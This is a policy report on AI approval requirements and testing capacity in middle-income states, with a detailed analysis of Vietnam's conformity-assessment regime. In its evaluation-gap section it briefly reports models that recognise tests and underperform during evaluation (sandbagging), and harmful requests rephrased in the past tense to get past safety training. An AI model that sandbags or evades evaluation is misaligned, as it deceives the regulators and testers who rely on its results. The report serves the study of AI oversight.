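# Testing Capacity and AI Approval Requirements in Middle-Income States

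## What does an approval requirement ask of a state?

An approval requirement for artificial intelligence (AI) forbids anyone to release or use a model, system or service until a public authority, or a body that the authority recognises, has accepted it. Governments have long required approval for medicines and aircraft, and some middle-income states now require it for AI or plan to. To apply the rule, a state needs someone who can tell an acceptable product from an unacceptable one. For AI, this usually means evaluation, which is testing a model or system to find out what it can do, how it fails and what harm it could cause. The United Kingdom has a standing public body for this work, the AI Security Institute, with its own staff and equipment, but few middle-income states have anything like it.

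### Which states are middle-income

"Middle-income" is a World Bank label. Every 1 July the Bank sorts economies by gross national income per person in the previous calendar year, in US dollars. Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) gives the current ranges as $1,176 to $4,635 for the lower-middle group and $4,636 to $14,375 for the upper-middle group. India and Kenya are in the lower group, and Brazil, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Malaysia are in the upper one.

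Vietnam joined the upper-middle-income group only in July 2026. It had been lower-middle-income since 2009 and crossed the line with an income of $4,970 per person, according to The Straits Times' *Vietnam, Philippines raised to World Bank's upper-middle-income status* (2026). ACPE's *World Bank Data Country Classifications July 2026* (2026), a list from a US accreditor of pharmacy schools, has the other seven right but still puts Vietnam in its old group. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) confirms that Vietnam was one of six economies that moved up this year and that none moved down. China may be the next to move. Human Progress' *China nearly enters the World Bank's high income group* reports that its income per person was $14,230, which is $145 below the top of the range.

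The middle-income label is a rough guide at best, because it measures average income, whereas a testing laboratory costs a lump sum that a large poor country may find more easily than a small, richer one. China is the obvious outlier among the eight states. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies, the United States produced 64.5% of "notable" AI models in 2024 and China produced 24.2%. A regulator in any of the other seven states should therefore expect most of the important models it reviews to come from abroad.

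### Licence, filing, conformity assessment, notification

Governments use several words for the paperwork that precedes a launch, and the words don't reliably show how much power the authority holds.

A firm subject only to notification tells the authority what it is doing and carries on. A licence is a permit that the firm must apply for and receive first. ASEAN's *Licensing*, written for the import and export of goods, defines licensing as a formal application for a special permit, required beforehand. Filing, or registration, falls between the two. It means entry in an official record, which may be automatic or may depend on the authority's consent. If officials can withhold the entry and the firm can't launch without it, filing is a form of approval.

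Conformity assessment is a check that a product meets legal or technical requirements, done either by the provider or by an outside body that issues a certificate. A law that bars a product from the market until a state-recognised body has certified it is also an approval requirement, but a law that lets the provider sign its own declaration and start selling is not. The European Union's AI Act contains both routes. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider carries out the assessment internally, although the Global Network Initiative's *"Hard" Governance in AI Deployment*, a guide from a coalition of companies and civil society groups, describes Article 43 as mandating third-party evaluation of high-risk systems.

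The terms used to describe China's rules vary. The same guide describes security self-assessments that developers must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before deployment, while a companion page, *"Hard" Governance in AI Development*, describes China as requiring a licence before deployment. A practical way to sort such cases is to ask whether the firm may lawfully launch if the authority never replies. If it may, the state has a notification rule, regardless of the term used in the statute.

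The choice between prior approval and notification matters a great deal to a state with few testers, because each product moved to notification frees staff for the rest. In a World Bank Group presentation, Marusic describes a precedent from industrial licensing in Egypt, where a reform keeps licences for businesses that pose a risk to the environment, health or safety, while most businesses only submit a notification. An AI law can make the same distinction if someone can identify which products are risky.

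### Approving a model, approving a system

A model is the trained core of an AI product, while a system is what people use. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model that processes text, images and audio, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. The developer builds the model, and the deployer, such as a bank or a hospital, uses it on its own customers or patients, often inside its own system.

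An authority that approves models has few applications, but each is very hard to assess because a general-purpose model has no single intended use to test it against. An authority that approves systems gets many applications, each raising a narrower question, such as whether a medical device does the one thing on its label. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval regulation of frontier models (general-purpose models among the most capable of their time), notes that the US Food and Drug Administration had already approved more than 800 medical devices with AI in them.

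System approval can miss flaws that products share. A few models underlie products in health care, finance and education, so a flaw in one model can appear in every product that depends on it, and a regulator looking at one hospital's chatbot may never see the pattern. Model approval misses whatever the deployer adds or removes, such as a filter that blocks harmful requests. It also gives a state little control over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. A state can forbid a bank to use such a model, but it can't recall copies that have already been downloaded.

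### One application from start to finish

Suppose a bank wants to offer customers an assistant that answers questions about loans in the national language. The assistant runs on a foreign developer's model, and the law requires approval.

Officials first decide whether the law covers the product and exactly what the bank is asking them to approve. The application could cover the model version, the bank's instructions to it, the filter around it, or all of these together. This step needs a workable legal definition and staff who understand the technology well enough to apply it. Definitions quickly become outdated. For example, some rules classify models by the computing power used to train them, but Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer while it answers, which a training threshold doesn't count. Mistakes at this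 stage are serious because if officials wrongly classify a product as low-risk, nobody tests it.

The authority next needs evidence about the model. The bank can describe the intended use and how it will handle complaints, but it probably can't say what data the developer trained the model on, what safety problems came up during development or how the model did in internal tests. Developers keep much of this information private, and some of it is proprietary. The authority therefore needs either a legal power to get it from the developer or an agreement under which the developer provides it. It also needs a way to protect trade secrets and staff who can notice what a file leaves out.

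Someone must then test the assistant. Tests include benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scores, and red-teaming, in which people or automated tools attack the system to find its weak points. A red team might try to extract another customer's data or coax the assistant into promising a loan that the bank would refuse. The authority needs skilled testers, computing power and access to the model, none of which is cheap. Local testing has one clear advantage, because models do worse in languages that are rare in their training data, and nobody abroad may have examined how the assistant behaves in the national language.

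Even a rich institute can't be certain from testing how a model will behave after release. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between results before release and behaviour in the world. In one of the studies they review, models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Other researchers got past safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and in experiments some have underperformed during evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging. A red team can therefore miss problems that a model has, especially if the team had little time or access.

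The authority needs a criterion for its decision, such as how many wrong answers about interest rates are too many, and should set it before the results come in. It has little to copy, because the safety frameworks that AI developers publish typically contain no explicit numerical risk thresholds of the kind used in aviation or nuclear power. There is also no established way to validate a developer's own judgement that a risk is acceptable. Without a fixed criterion, officials have discretion over the decision or its timing. The authority also needs the power to refuse an applicant that matters to the government, and a rule on how soon a refused applicant may reapply.

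After approval, the developer updates the model and the bank rewrites its instructions, so after a few months customers are using something that no official has examined. Monitoring requires a channel for incident reports, a rule on which changes trigger a new review, and the power to suspend the service. It can also reveal problems that testing missed. A medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions found clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses from models with strong benchmark scores.

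Most governments can find lawyers and administrators for much of this. But they can't staff testing from an ordinary ministry, and the approval decision depends on it. Even *Certified Safe*, which supports approval, called for early groundwork. It set out three urgent priorities, then four further measures for regulators to pursue seriously before applying approval to frontier models.

### When is an approval credible?

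From here on, a credible approval means one where the approved model is less likely to be unsafe than applicant models overall. If approved models are exactly as risky as the applicants, approval provides no information about safety.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this precise. Let *u* be the share of applicants that are unsafe, *s* the share of unsafe applicants that the review catches, and *f* the share of safe applicants that it wrongly fails. Then:

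P(unsafe, given approval) = *u*(1 − *s*) / [*u*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *u*)(1 − *f*)]

The figures in this example are invented to show how the arithmetic works. Of 1,000 applicants, 100 are unsafe. A real test catches 80% of the unsafe applicants and wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. A paper review, in which officials only read what the applicant sends, catches 20% of the unsafe applicants and also wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. A rubber stamp approves every applicant.

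| Kind of review | Unsafe models approved | Safe models approved | Unsafe share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real test | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |
| Paper review | 80 | 810 | 9.0% |
| Rubber stamp | 100 | 900 | 10.0% |

The real test cuts the risk to about a quarter of its original level, while the paper review barely reduces it. The paper review still narrowly meets the definition of credible given above, so credibility is a matter of degree, and a state can satisfy the definition while achieving very little.

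How much a review lowers the risk depends on the gap between *s* and *f*. It lowers the risk only if it fails unsafe models more often than safe ones. An authority that rejected 10% of models by lottery would look strict, but the models it approved would be, on average, as dangerous as the full pool submitted.

The paper review and the real test each refuse 90 safe models. The paper review refuses 110 models in total, so it keeps out only 20 unsafe ones. The real test refuses 170 and keeps out 80 unsafe ones, though slightly more than half of its refusals are also mistakes. A state that can't test therefore imposes the same burden on developers of safe models for a quarter of the benefit.

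This arguably understates the value of weak review, because the prospect of any scrutiny may change who applies. Suppose half of the unsafe applicants stay away or fix their product first, leaving 50 unsafe models and, for simplicity, the same 900 safe ones. The paper review then approves 40 unsafe models and 810 safe ones, and the unsafe share of approved models falls to 4.7%. Most of that gain comes from deterrence, which lasts only while developers believe the review might catch them. At a catch rate of 20%, they would learn fairly soon that it usually doesn't.

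Even with the real test, the unsafe share of approvals can rise. If some unsafe models behave well only because they recognise the test, and the catch rate drops from 80% to 40%, the share rises from 2.4% to 6.9%. Repeat applications also raise it, even if the catch rate stays at 80%. If every refused applicant tries once more, and the second result is independent of the first, 36 of the 100 unsafe models are approved instead of 20, and the unsafe share is 3.9%.

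## Which middle-income states require approval?

As of December 2026, two middle-income states, China and Vietnam, clearly have an approval requirement for AI in force. Kazakhstan also has an AI law, but most firms there can launch a product without approval. Malaysia and Brazil are working on bills that rely mainly on firms assessing themselves. India hasn't published a proposal yet, though one press report suggests that it may require safety tests before the release of powerful models. The rules in force apply to systems or services, and none clearly requires approval of a model as such.

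The table's last column shows whether a firm may lawfully launch if the authority never replies, which distinguishes approval from notification.

| State | What triggers the duty | Who decides | Who tests | Status in December 2026 | Launch without a reply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Putting a high-risk system into use | A recognised conformity assessment body for some systems, the provider for others | The body or the provider | In force since March 2026 | Not where the system needs a certificate |
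| China | Offering the public a generative AI service that could sway opinion | Cyberspace Administration of China | Mainly the provider, which files a self-assessment | In force since 2023 | No |
| Kazakhstan | Applying for a place on a list of trusted high-risk systems | The government agency for the industry | An auditor under contract to the owner | In force since January 2026 | Yes, with a possible exception for critical infrastructure |
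| India | Possibly the public release of a powerful model | Undecided | Undecided | Under consideration, consultation paper delayed | Undecided |
| Malaysia | Developing or deploying a high-risk system | A new central AI authority, with sector regulators | Probably the firm, under supervision | Bill due in Parliament by early 2027 | Apparently yes |
| Brazil | Placing a high-risk system on the market | The firm, subject to later supervision | The firm | Bill, passed by the Senate in December 2024 | Yes |
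| Indonesia | Offering an online service of any kind | Communications ministry | Nobody | Registration rule in force since 2020, AI regulations drafted in 2025 | No, the service must register first |

Vietnam's rule depends on which systems the government counts as high-risk. *AI View* (2026), a digest from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, reported in July that the government had designated official high-risk categories.

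### Kazakhstan audits the owners who ask for it

Kazakhstan's law *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took effect on 18 January 2026. Article 17 divides AI systems into minimal, medium and high risk, and leaves the classification to each system's owner or possessor.

The definitions classify systems by what would happen if they failed or stopped running. A high-risk system is one whose disruption could cause an emergency or seriously damage defence, the economy, infrastructure or people's lives. This suits software that controls a power grid better than it suits a chatbot, which can do harm while running normally, for instance by coaching a fraudster. An owner could read "disruption" to include bad answers, but has little reason to, because the documentation duty grows with the system's impact.

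All owners must manage risks throughout the system's life and update their risk analysis at least once a year. The law also bans some functions, such as manipulation that pushes people into harmful decisions. An owner who discovers such a risk must act immediately, if necessary by shutting the system down. But the law doesn't require anyone outside the firm to check any of this before launch.

Articles 19 and 20 of Kazakhstan's AI law cover the audit. Government agencies publish lists of trusted high-risk systems in their industries, and an owner who wants a system listed must have it audited. AIPPI's *Kazakhstan Adopts its First AI Law* describes participation as optional. According to Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan introduces mandatory audits for high-risk AI systems*, the owner submits a request, proof of intellectual property rights and a positive audit conclusion. Officials have ten working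 days to review the system's purpose, functions and documents, and five more to publish the entry. If they find inconsistencies, the owner may correct the documents and reapply.

Ten working days is long enough to read a file but probably too short to test a high-risk system, so the auditor makes the technical judgement. Legal 500, a guide to law firms, describes auditors as qualified persons or entities working under an agreement with the client, which means the system's owner is the auditor's client. The auditor follows the country's existing rules for information systems and adds two checks specific to AI, one on the quality and lawful use of the training data and one for banned functions. The training data check will be hard to do properly when the system runs on a foreign model whose developer keeps the data private.

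Some accounts make the regime sound stricter than this. Digital Watch uses the word "mandatory" in its headline, but the procedure it describes covers only owners who apply for listing. Khamidullina and Greshnikov (2026), lawyers at a Kazakh firm, write in *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan* that high-risk systems classed as critical information and communications infrastructure must undergo an audit and pass tests against information-security requirements. The AI law itself holds these systems to the same information-security requirements as state systems, but it mentions audits only in connection with the trusted lists.

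The two lawyers may be drawing on Kazakhstan's other information-security legislation. If a system has to pass those tests before it goes live, Kazakhstan does require approval for a small group of systems. The requirement would mostly concern protection against intruders and breakdowns, though, so a system could pass while giving users poor advice.

An authority that wanted to go further would also struggle to work out whom to ask for evidence. Khamidullina and Greshnikov point out that the law does not define a developer, which makes it hard to divide responsibility between a foreign supplier such as OpenAI, the local company that integrates the model and the Kazakh owner. They also consider the administrative fines insignificant for medium and large businesses, although bad publicity could cost a bank or telecoms operator more than the fine.

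The trusted lists could still become compulsory in practice, for example if ministries decided to buy only listed systems, though the AI law doesn't require them to.

### India may require tests before release

In December 2025 India's government told the upper house of parliament that the country didn't need a dedicated AI law at that stage, because existing laws and sector regulators could handle the risks. On 23 October 2026 the electronics and IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the risks now warranted one. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reports both statements and notes that Vaishnaw gave no reason for the change.

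In a speech on 8 October, Vaishnaw had already promised a consultation paper within a month. IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reported that the paper would focus on safety, with deepfakes as the main example, and that industry would be primarily responsible for dealing with the risks. That isn't obviously a plan for official approval.

The suggestion of compulsory testing comes from a weaker source. On 16 November, Akila News (2026), a Gujarati-language regional news site, relayed an unnamed report that the government was considering requiring safety testing before advanced models are released to the public. The most powerful models might get separate rules, and the banking, stock market and telecoms regulators might write their own. According to the same item, the ministry could publish its paper in December and allow about 60 days for comments, and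 the government might move to legislation in Parliament's Budget session. The site says all of this is still under consideration.

By 6 December the consultation paper was late. The ministry cited developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). The delay makes the reported timetable tight. The Budget session usually opens around the end of January, and a 60-day comment period starting in mid-December would last until mid-February. To introduce a bill in that session, the government would have to draft it very quickly after the comment period or before reading the comments.

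Even if the November report is accurate, a testing duty would not necessarily be an approval requirement. The government might let developers run the tests and publish the results, leaving the release decision to them. Or it might forbid release until an Indian body has accepted the results, which would be an approval requirement. In March 2024, the government issued an advisory asking companies to seek permission for certain models, but withdrew it after sharp criticism (Carnegie India, 2024).

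India at least has a body that could take on some of the work. The Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, lists an AI Safety Institute among the new institutions in India's governance framework. The law would determine whether the institute could demand access to a foreign developer's model or stop a release. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says India must also answer basic legal questions about responsibility and redress while it promotes AI at scale.

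Vaishnaw seems to see evaluation partly as a job for several governments. In the October speech that EconoTimes covered, the minister urged the countries with the leading AI ecosystems to agree on shared principles for evaluating AI.

### Malaysia's high-risk tier is very large

Malaysia's AI Governance Bill is known mainly from a consultation paper, which the National AI Office published on 10 July 2026 and opened to comments for three weeks. The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027* (2026) reported in September that the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, expected to bring the bill to Parliament by the first quarter of 2027. By October, the bill was expected in early 2027 and would subject high-risk systems to stricter safety controls, testing and human oversight, according to The Star's *Gobind* (2026).

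Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia public consultation on the AI Governance Bill* (2026) describes three proposed tiers of AI systems. The bill would prohibit systems developed or deployed with intent to cause harm. A system that creates a risk of harm without that intent would be high-risk, and one with no foreseeable material harm would be low-risk. "Harm" means death, bodily injury, unlawful deprivation of fundamental liberty, or contravention of any written law.

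Taken literally, this makes the high-risk tier enormous. A bank's loan assistant could break a consumer-protection rule by misstating an interest rate, and most chatbots that deal with customers could make similar errors. The paper tells assessors to consider how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it would affect and whether it could be undone, so the final rules will presumably narrow the tier. If Malaysia made approval compulsory for the whole tier as it stands, the authority would probably receive far more applications than it could examine.

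For now, the paper contains no approval step. Firms with high-risk systems would have to assess and document the risks, keep internal controls, provide human oversight and monitor the systems in use. A new central AI authority would supervise assessments and support testing, and it could delegate powers to existing sector regulators with the necessary expertise. This wording suggests that firms would do most of the testing themselves. Digital Policy Alert's *National AI Office closes consultation on AI Governance Bill including testing requirements* (2026) reasonably classifies the proposal under "testing requirement", but a firm can be required to test without needing approval.

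CyberPeace's *Malaysia's First AI Law Is Coming. Here's What's Actually in It* draws a similar contrast with the European Union, whose AI Act relies on conformity assessment before deployment. Malaysia is starting with broad principles and leaving the detail to later guidelines, which leaves some room to require approval later. Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026), a Malaysian law firm, explain that the authority could set mandatory or voluntary requirements by risk tier and tailor them by sector or class of system. Unless the bill limits this power, the authority might be able to require approval for medical systems, for example, without a new act.

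The bill would also cover foreign products, since it would apply to any system that a deployer established in Malaysia uses, wherever the servers are. Officials could then hold a local company responsible even when the developer has no office in the country, but this alone would not give them the developer's test results.

Malaysia is also preparing to test AI. On 24 November 2026 Gobind told Parliament that the government was developing a Malaysia AI Safety Institute to research, test and assess safety risks and to work out evaluation methods and standards, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). The bill would add a duty to report incidents, which the consultation paper defines to include near misses. This seems a sensible order for a state with few testers, since officials could learn how products fail in Malaysian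 hospitals and banks before having to predict those failures. But some people will encounter unsafe products before officials learn how they fail.

### Brazil, Indonesia and other states

Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 passed the Senate in December 2024 and went to the Chamber of Deputies. The Senate's version wouldn't generally require a firm to get regulators' consent before launching a high-risk AI system. The firm would instead have to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, a written analysis of the system's risks to people's rights and the measures to reduce them. The data protection authority would coordinate supervision with sector regulators, and they could examine the assessment and penalise the firm for a bad one.

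Indonesia's government drafted two presidential regulations in 2025, one containing a national AI roadmap and one on AI ethics. Officials presented them as direction for ministries and guidance for industry, and neither was a licensing scheme for models.

An older Indonesian rule comes closer to controlling entry. Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020 requires private online services, including foreign ones, to register with the communications ministry, which can block those that don't. In July 2022 the ministry briefly blocked PayPal and the games platform Steam for not registering. A chatbot offered to Indonesians is also an online service, so the ministry already has some power to block it. But registration mostly concerns who runs the service and how to reach them, and involves no test of the AI.

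Nigeria, Kenya, Egypt, Turkey, Pakistan and the Philippines appear to have no approval requirement for AI models in force. Legislators in some of these states have proposed AI laws, such as a Turkish bill of June 2024 that would require high-risk systems to be registered and undergo conformity assessment. Such bills show that the idea of official checks has spread, but they are poor evidence of what a state will do, because many never come to a vote.

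### Who would approve the model itself?

The legal definitions show a preference for regulating systems rather than models. Kazakhstan's law defines a model separately from a system, then applies its risk classes, risk management and audit requirements to systems. Malaysia's paper counts a company that trains a model as a developer, but the bill would regulate the operative system through which people use the AI. Vietnam's conformity assessment also applies to systems, and China's filing duty arises when someone offers a service to the public.

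A developer that only publishes an open-weight model would therefore, in principle, not need approval under most of these rules. Officials would first come across the model when a local firm built a product on it. Five Vietnamese banks using the same model for high-risk purposes could need five assessments, and no one might be responsible for the underlying model.

India's reported plan would instead start with powerful models. India would then have to define "powerful" and decide whether the duty falls on a foreign developer that makes its model available in India, or only on the Indian company that sells access to it.

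## How does Vietnam's approval system work, and who does the testing?

Under Vietnam's AI law, the company that launches a high-risk system usually assesses it itself. The government lists 46 kinds of high-risk system, and only six need a certificate from an outside body. In mid-2026 it was still unclear which bodies could issue one.

The rules come in three layers. Law 134/2025/QH15, in force since 1 March 2026, creates the duties. VGP, the government's news portal, provides an English translation in *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Decree 142/2026, in force since 1 May, adds the procedures. The Prime Minister of Vietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in force since 15 August, lists the high-risk systems. Earlier proposals included an independent National AI Committee, but the final plan instead made the Ministry of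 Science and Technology the lead coordinator, according to VietnamPlus' *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence*.

### From classification to launch

Most duties fall on the provider, which the law defines as whoever puts a system on the market or into use under its own name, regardless of who built it. A Vietnamese bank that puts its brand on an assistant running on a foreign model is therefore that assistant's provider.

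The provider starts by classifying the system. A high-risk system could significantly harm people's lives, health or rights, the public interest or national security. A medium-risk system could confuse or manipulate people who don't realise they are dealing with AI. Everything else is low-risk. The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins explains in *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) that only systems on the official list carry the heavier duties, so in practice the provider checks whether its system is listed.

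The provider is legally responsible for the accuracy of its classification, according to Nam Dương's newspaper legal advice column, *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?* A provider that can't decide on a classification may ask the ministry for guidance. The ministry will also offer an electronic classification tool, but Index.vn's *Classification of AI system risk levels into high, medium and low* describes it as advisory, and using it doesn't start an approval procedure.

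For a medium-risk or high-risk system, the provider then writes a file on the system's purpose, users, main input data and safeguards, and notifies the ministry through a national AI portal before launch. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) describes this notice as a self-declaration, which automatically produces an identification code and an electronic confirmation. No official has to read the file first, so this step is not an approval.

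The file may contain very little about the underlying model. Decree 142 requires only information within the provider's lawful access and control, and generally doesn't require source code, model parameters or raw training data. When inspectors investigate an incident or a violation after launch, they can demand more, including logs and training data, but a bank that uses a foreign model may have no training data to provide.

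High-risk systems also need a conformity assessment before use. The assessor checks whether the provider meets the duties in Article 14 of the law:

- managing risks and reviewing them regularly
- controlling the quality of training, testing and operational data
- keeping technical records and logs
- designing the system so that people can oversee it and intervene
- meeting the rules on transparency and incidents
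- explaining the system's purpose and general workings to officials and the public.

None of these duties has a numerical threshold, such as a maximum error rate for a surgical robot, so two competent assessors could disagree about whether the same robot complies.

After the assessment, the provider publishes the results on the portal and starts operating the system. A significant change requires a new assessment. VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026), another law firm's guide, gives changes to functions or data sources, and incidents, as triggers. Tilleke & Gibbins describe a narrower rule, under which a change matters if it affects the original assessment results. The decree separately tells providers to review their safeguards after a significant change in the model, data, operating method or purpose, according to Nam Dương, in *How is the high-risk artificial intelligence system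 managed from May 2026?*

The provider will usually decide whether a change is significant, though an inspector may later disagree. This is hard to judge when the product runs on a foreign developer's model, because the developer may update the model without saying what changed. Adding such a model can itself raise the product's risk level and require a new classification, as Viet Law's *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam* warns startups that build on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

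Officials do most of their work after launch. They inspect high-risk systems periodically and whenever they see signs of a violation. If they find a dishonest declaration, they can order the provider to reclassify the system or suspend its use. According to Viet An Law, the managing agency may also require an independent assessment of a high-risk system. That would let officials demand outside testing case by case, even where the list permits self-assessment.

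### Outside certification mostly covers the state's own systems

Decision 33 assigns each entry on the list to one of two routes. In the first, the provider may assess the system itself or hire a recognised body to do so. In the second, a recognised body must certify the system.

| Sector | Listed systems | Need an outside certificate | What the certificate covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 31 | 0 | |
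| Ethnic and religious affairs | 7 | 4 | Final decisions on who qualifies for ethnic policies; stopping or recovering benefits on suspicion of fraud; allocating budgets; inferring ethnicity or religion for administrative measures |
| Education | 3 | 0 | |
| Healthcare | 2 | 1 | Robots that treat a patient's body without a professional confirming each adjustment |
| Banking | 2 | 0 | |
| Judicial proceedings | 1 | 1 | Large-scale biometric identification in public-interest civil cases |
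| **Total** | **46** | **6** | |

The approval requirement therefore covers 13% of the list. Five of the six systems do the work of government agencies or courts, and the sixth is a medical robot that a company would sell mainly to hospitals. The certifiers' customers would mostly be public authorities and their contractors. The certifiers' independence is especially important because the state would recognise and monitor the bodies that judge its own systems. The law requires certifiers to be independent and technically capable.

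A certifier might also find that some of these systems conflict with the law. Article 27 forbids AI from replacing the authority of public decision-makers, yet one entry describes a system that makes the final decision on who is eligible for support. Officials might satisfy the law by keeping the ability to step in, but a stricter certifier could reasonably refuse to certify the system.

Under the transport entries, the provider may self-assess software that guides aircraft to land in poor visibility, or an autopilot that makes its own decisions in abnormal situations, probably because aviation already has its own approvals. Products containing AI must also comply with the specialised laws for their industry, and two of the aviation entries exclude conventional systems type-certified before the civil aviation law took effect. Aviation inspectors may still examine the aircraft, though they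 may not know how to test the AI inside it.

The boundary between self-assessment and certification is less clear in healthcare. The self-assessment entry includes fully autonomous robots that take part in surgery. The entry that requires a certificate covers robots that treat patients without confirmation of each adjustment. An autonomous surgical robot seems to fit both descriptions, and its manufacturer would have an obvious reason to choose self-assessment.

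Many entries on the list apply only if no person approves the output. For example, an automatic credit system is on the list if it makes the final decision, no credit officer independently approves the loan, and the amount reaches a threshold set by the State Bank of Vietnam. A bank can take the system off the list, and avoid the assessment, by adding an officer. This probably makes customers safer if the officer reads the applications, but it doesn't help them if the officer approves whatever the software recommends.

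The list also leaves out most medical AI. Both healthcare entries concern surgery or physical treatment, so the list doesn't include hospital chatbots or programs that read X-rays.

### Who can certify, and against what standard?

On 12 May 2026, VCI Legal wrote that it was unclear which organisations were officially licensed to assess AI systems. On 5 June, Tilleke & Gibbins listed guidance on assessment methods as still missing from the regime. So in mid-2026 Vietnam required certificates but had no publicly identified certifier and no finished method for assessing AI. The government may have recognised a certifier since then.

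A certificate's value will depend largely on how certifiers assess the AI system. The February draft of the decree provided for both technical testing and an examination of the provider's file, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines concerning performance monitoring requirements*. VCI Legal describes the final procedure as an assessment based on the provider's technical documents. If certifiers only read those documents, they will issue certificates without testing the systems themselves.

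Vietnam has general rules that could fill part of the gap. In April the science ministry issued *Circular 14/2026/TT-BKHCN standard, technical regulation conformity declaration and assessment methods* (2026), which covers how firms declare and assess conformity with technical standards. The circular isn't specific to AI, and a certifier who follows it still needs an AI standard to test against.

Five American business groups have suggested ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, in a letter to Vietnam's prime minister (BSA, *U.S. Business Community Concerns Regarding Decree Guiding the Implementation of the Law*, 2026). Accepting the standard would save international firms some duplicate work. But a firm can have good management procedures and still sell an inaccurate robot, so the standard could replace only part of a product test.

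Vietnam doesn't automatically accept foreign certificates. The law encourages international cooperation on recognising assessment results, so recognition itself depends on later decisions. A general circular from the science ministry, *Quy định chi tiết việc ký kết, thực hiện các hiệp định* (2026), covers mutual recognition agreements and unilateral recognition, in which Vietnam accepts another state's results without asking for the same in return. Vietnam could therefore accept foreign AI certificates, if it found suitable ones, before it has certifiers of its own.

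Authorities can also consider results from a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial with lighter rules, when they decide whether to recognise a conformity assessment or reduce a provider's duties. The decree creates three levels of trial. Provincial governments confirm trials at the lower two levels if they stay within one province, and ministries confirm those that cross provincial borders. The Ministry of Public Security handles the third level, which includes systems that process state secrets or connect to critical national infrastructure.

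A sandbox may be the most practical way for the maker of a surgical robot to collect evidence while certifiers are scarce. VCI Legal points out that it isn't a licence to sell the robot. The provider must carry insurance or an equivalent guarantee if the trial directly threatens people's lives. A provincial government also seems unlikely to have better AI testers than the ministry in Hanoi.

Under the law, the state is to build capacity by investing in testing platforms, attracting investors to testing centres and auditing facilities, and helping small firms pay for their assessments. It is also to give small firms free self-assessment tools and model documents. The tools may reduce paperwork quite quickly, but testing centres will probably take longer to set up because they need trained staff.

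### A chatbot, a credit system and a surgical robot

The decree classifies systems rather than models, so it covers a general-purpose model only as part of a product such as a chatbot. A chatbot for the public would usually be medium-risk. Its provider must classify it, prepare the file and notify the ministry before launch. The provider must also make sure users know they are talking to AI, and put machine-readable marks on any audio, images or video the chatbot generates. If officials ask, the provider must explain the chatbot's purpose, main inputs, safeguards and general workings, but it can keep the source code secret.

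The AI law doesn't require anyone to assess the chatbot's conformity before launch, so a provider can release it without an outside check on whether it gives dangerous medical advice in Vietnamese. Officials can discover such problems later through reports, random checks or assessments by independent organisations. Providers must report emergencies within 72 hours and other serious incidents within five working days, then follow up within 15 days.

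| | Public chatbot | Automatic approval of large loans | Robot that needs a medical certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual risk class | Medium | High | High |
| Notice before launch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conformity assessment | None | By the provider or a body it hires | By a recognised body |
| Foreign provider needs | No local presence under the high-risk rules | A legal contact point in Vietnam | A commercial presence or authorised representative in Vietnam |
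| Can the provider launch without outside acceptance? | Yes | Yes | No, once the transition ends |

The local-presence rule gives officials someone to contact, but Tilleke & Gibbins note that the decree leaves unclear how the rule applies to cross-border services. Under the law, if a high-risk system causes damage despite full compliance, the deployer must normally compensate the victim first and then seek reimbursement from the provider or developer. This gives deployers such as hospitals and banks a financial reason to check a supplier's model before using it.

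BSA and the other business groups wanted lighter rules for chatbots. In their letter, they asked Vietnam not to classify general-purpose AI as high-risk or medium-risk unless someone uses it for a specific risky purpose. They also proposed that generative systems count as low-risk once they meet the labelling rules. This has some logic, since the medium-risk class exists mainly to stop people from mistaking AI for something else. But providers of low-risk systems don't have to notify the ministry, so officials would lose their record of which chatbots Vietnamese people use.

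### The deadlines and the argument over delay

Listed systems in operation before 15 August 2026 must comply before 1 March 2027, or before 1 September 2027 if they are in healthcare, education or finance. Those that start operating in the six months after 15 August must comply before 1 March 2027, whatever their sector. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026) gives the same dates.

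As a result, a surgical robot that entered service on 14 August 2026 has until September 2027 to comply, but one that entered service two days later has only until March 2027.

In December 2026, a provider can apparently launch a listed system before anyone has assessed it, even though the law makes assessment a condition of use. Systems launched from mid-February 2027 get no grace period. If Vietnam still has no working certifier by then, providers will have no lawful way to launch new systems in the six certificate categories unless the government accepts sandbox results or foreign certificates.

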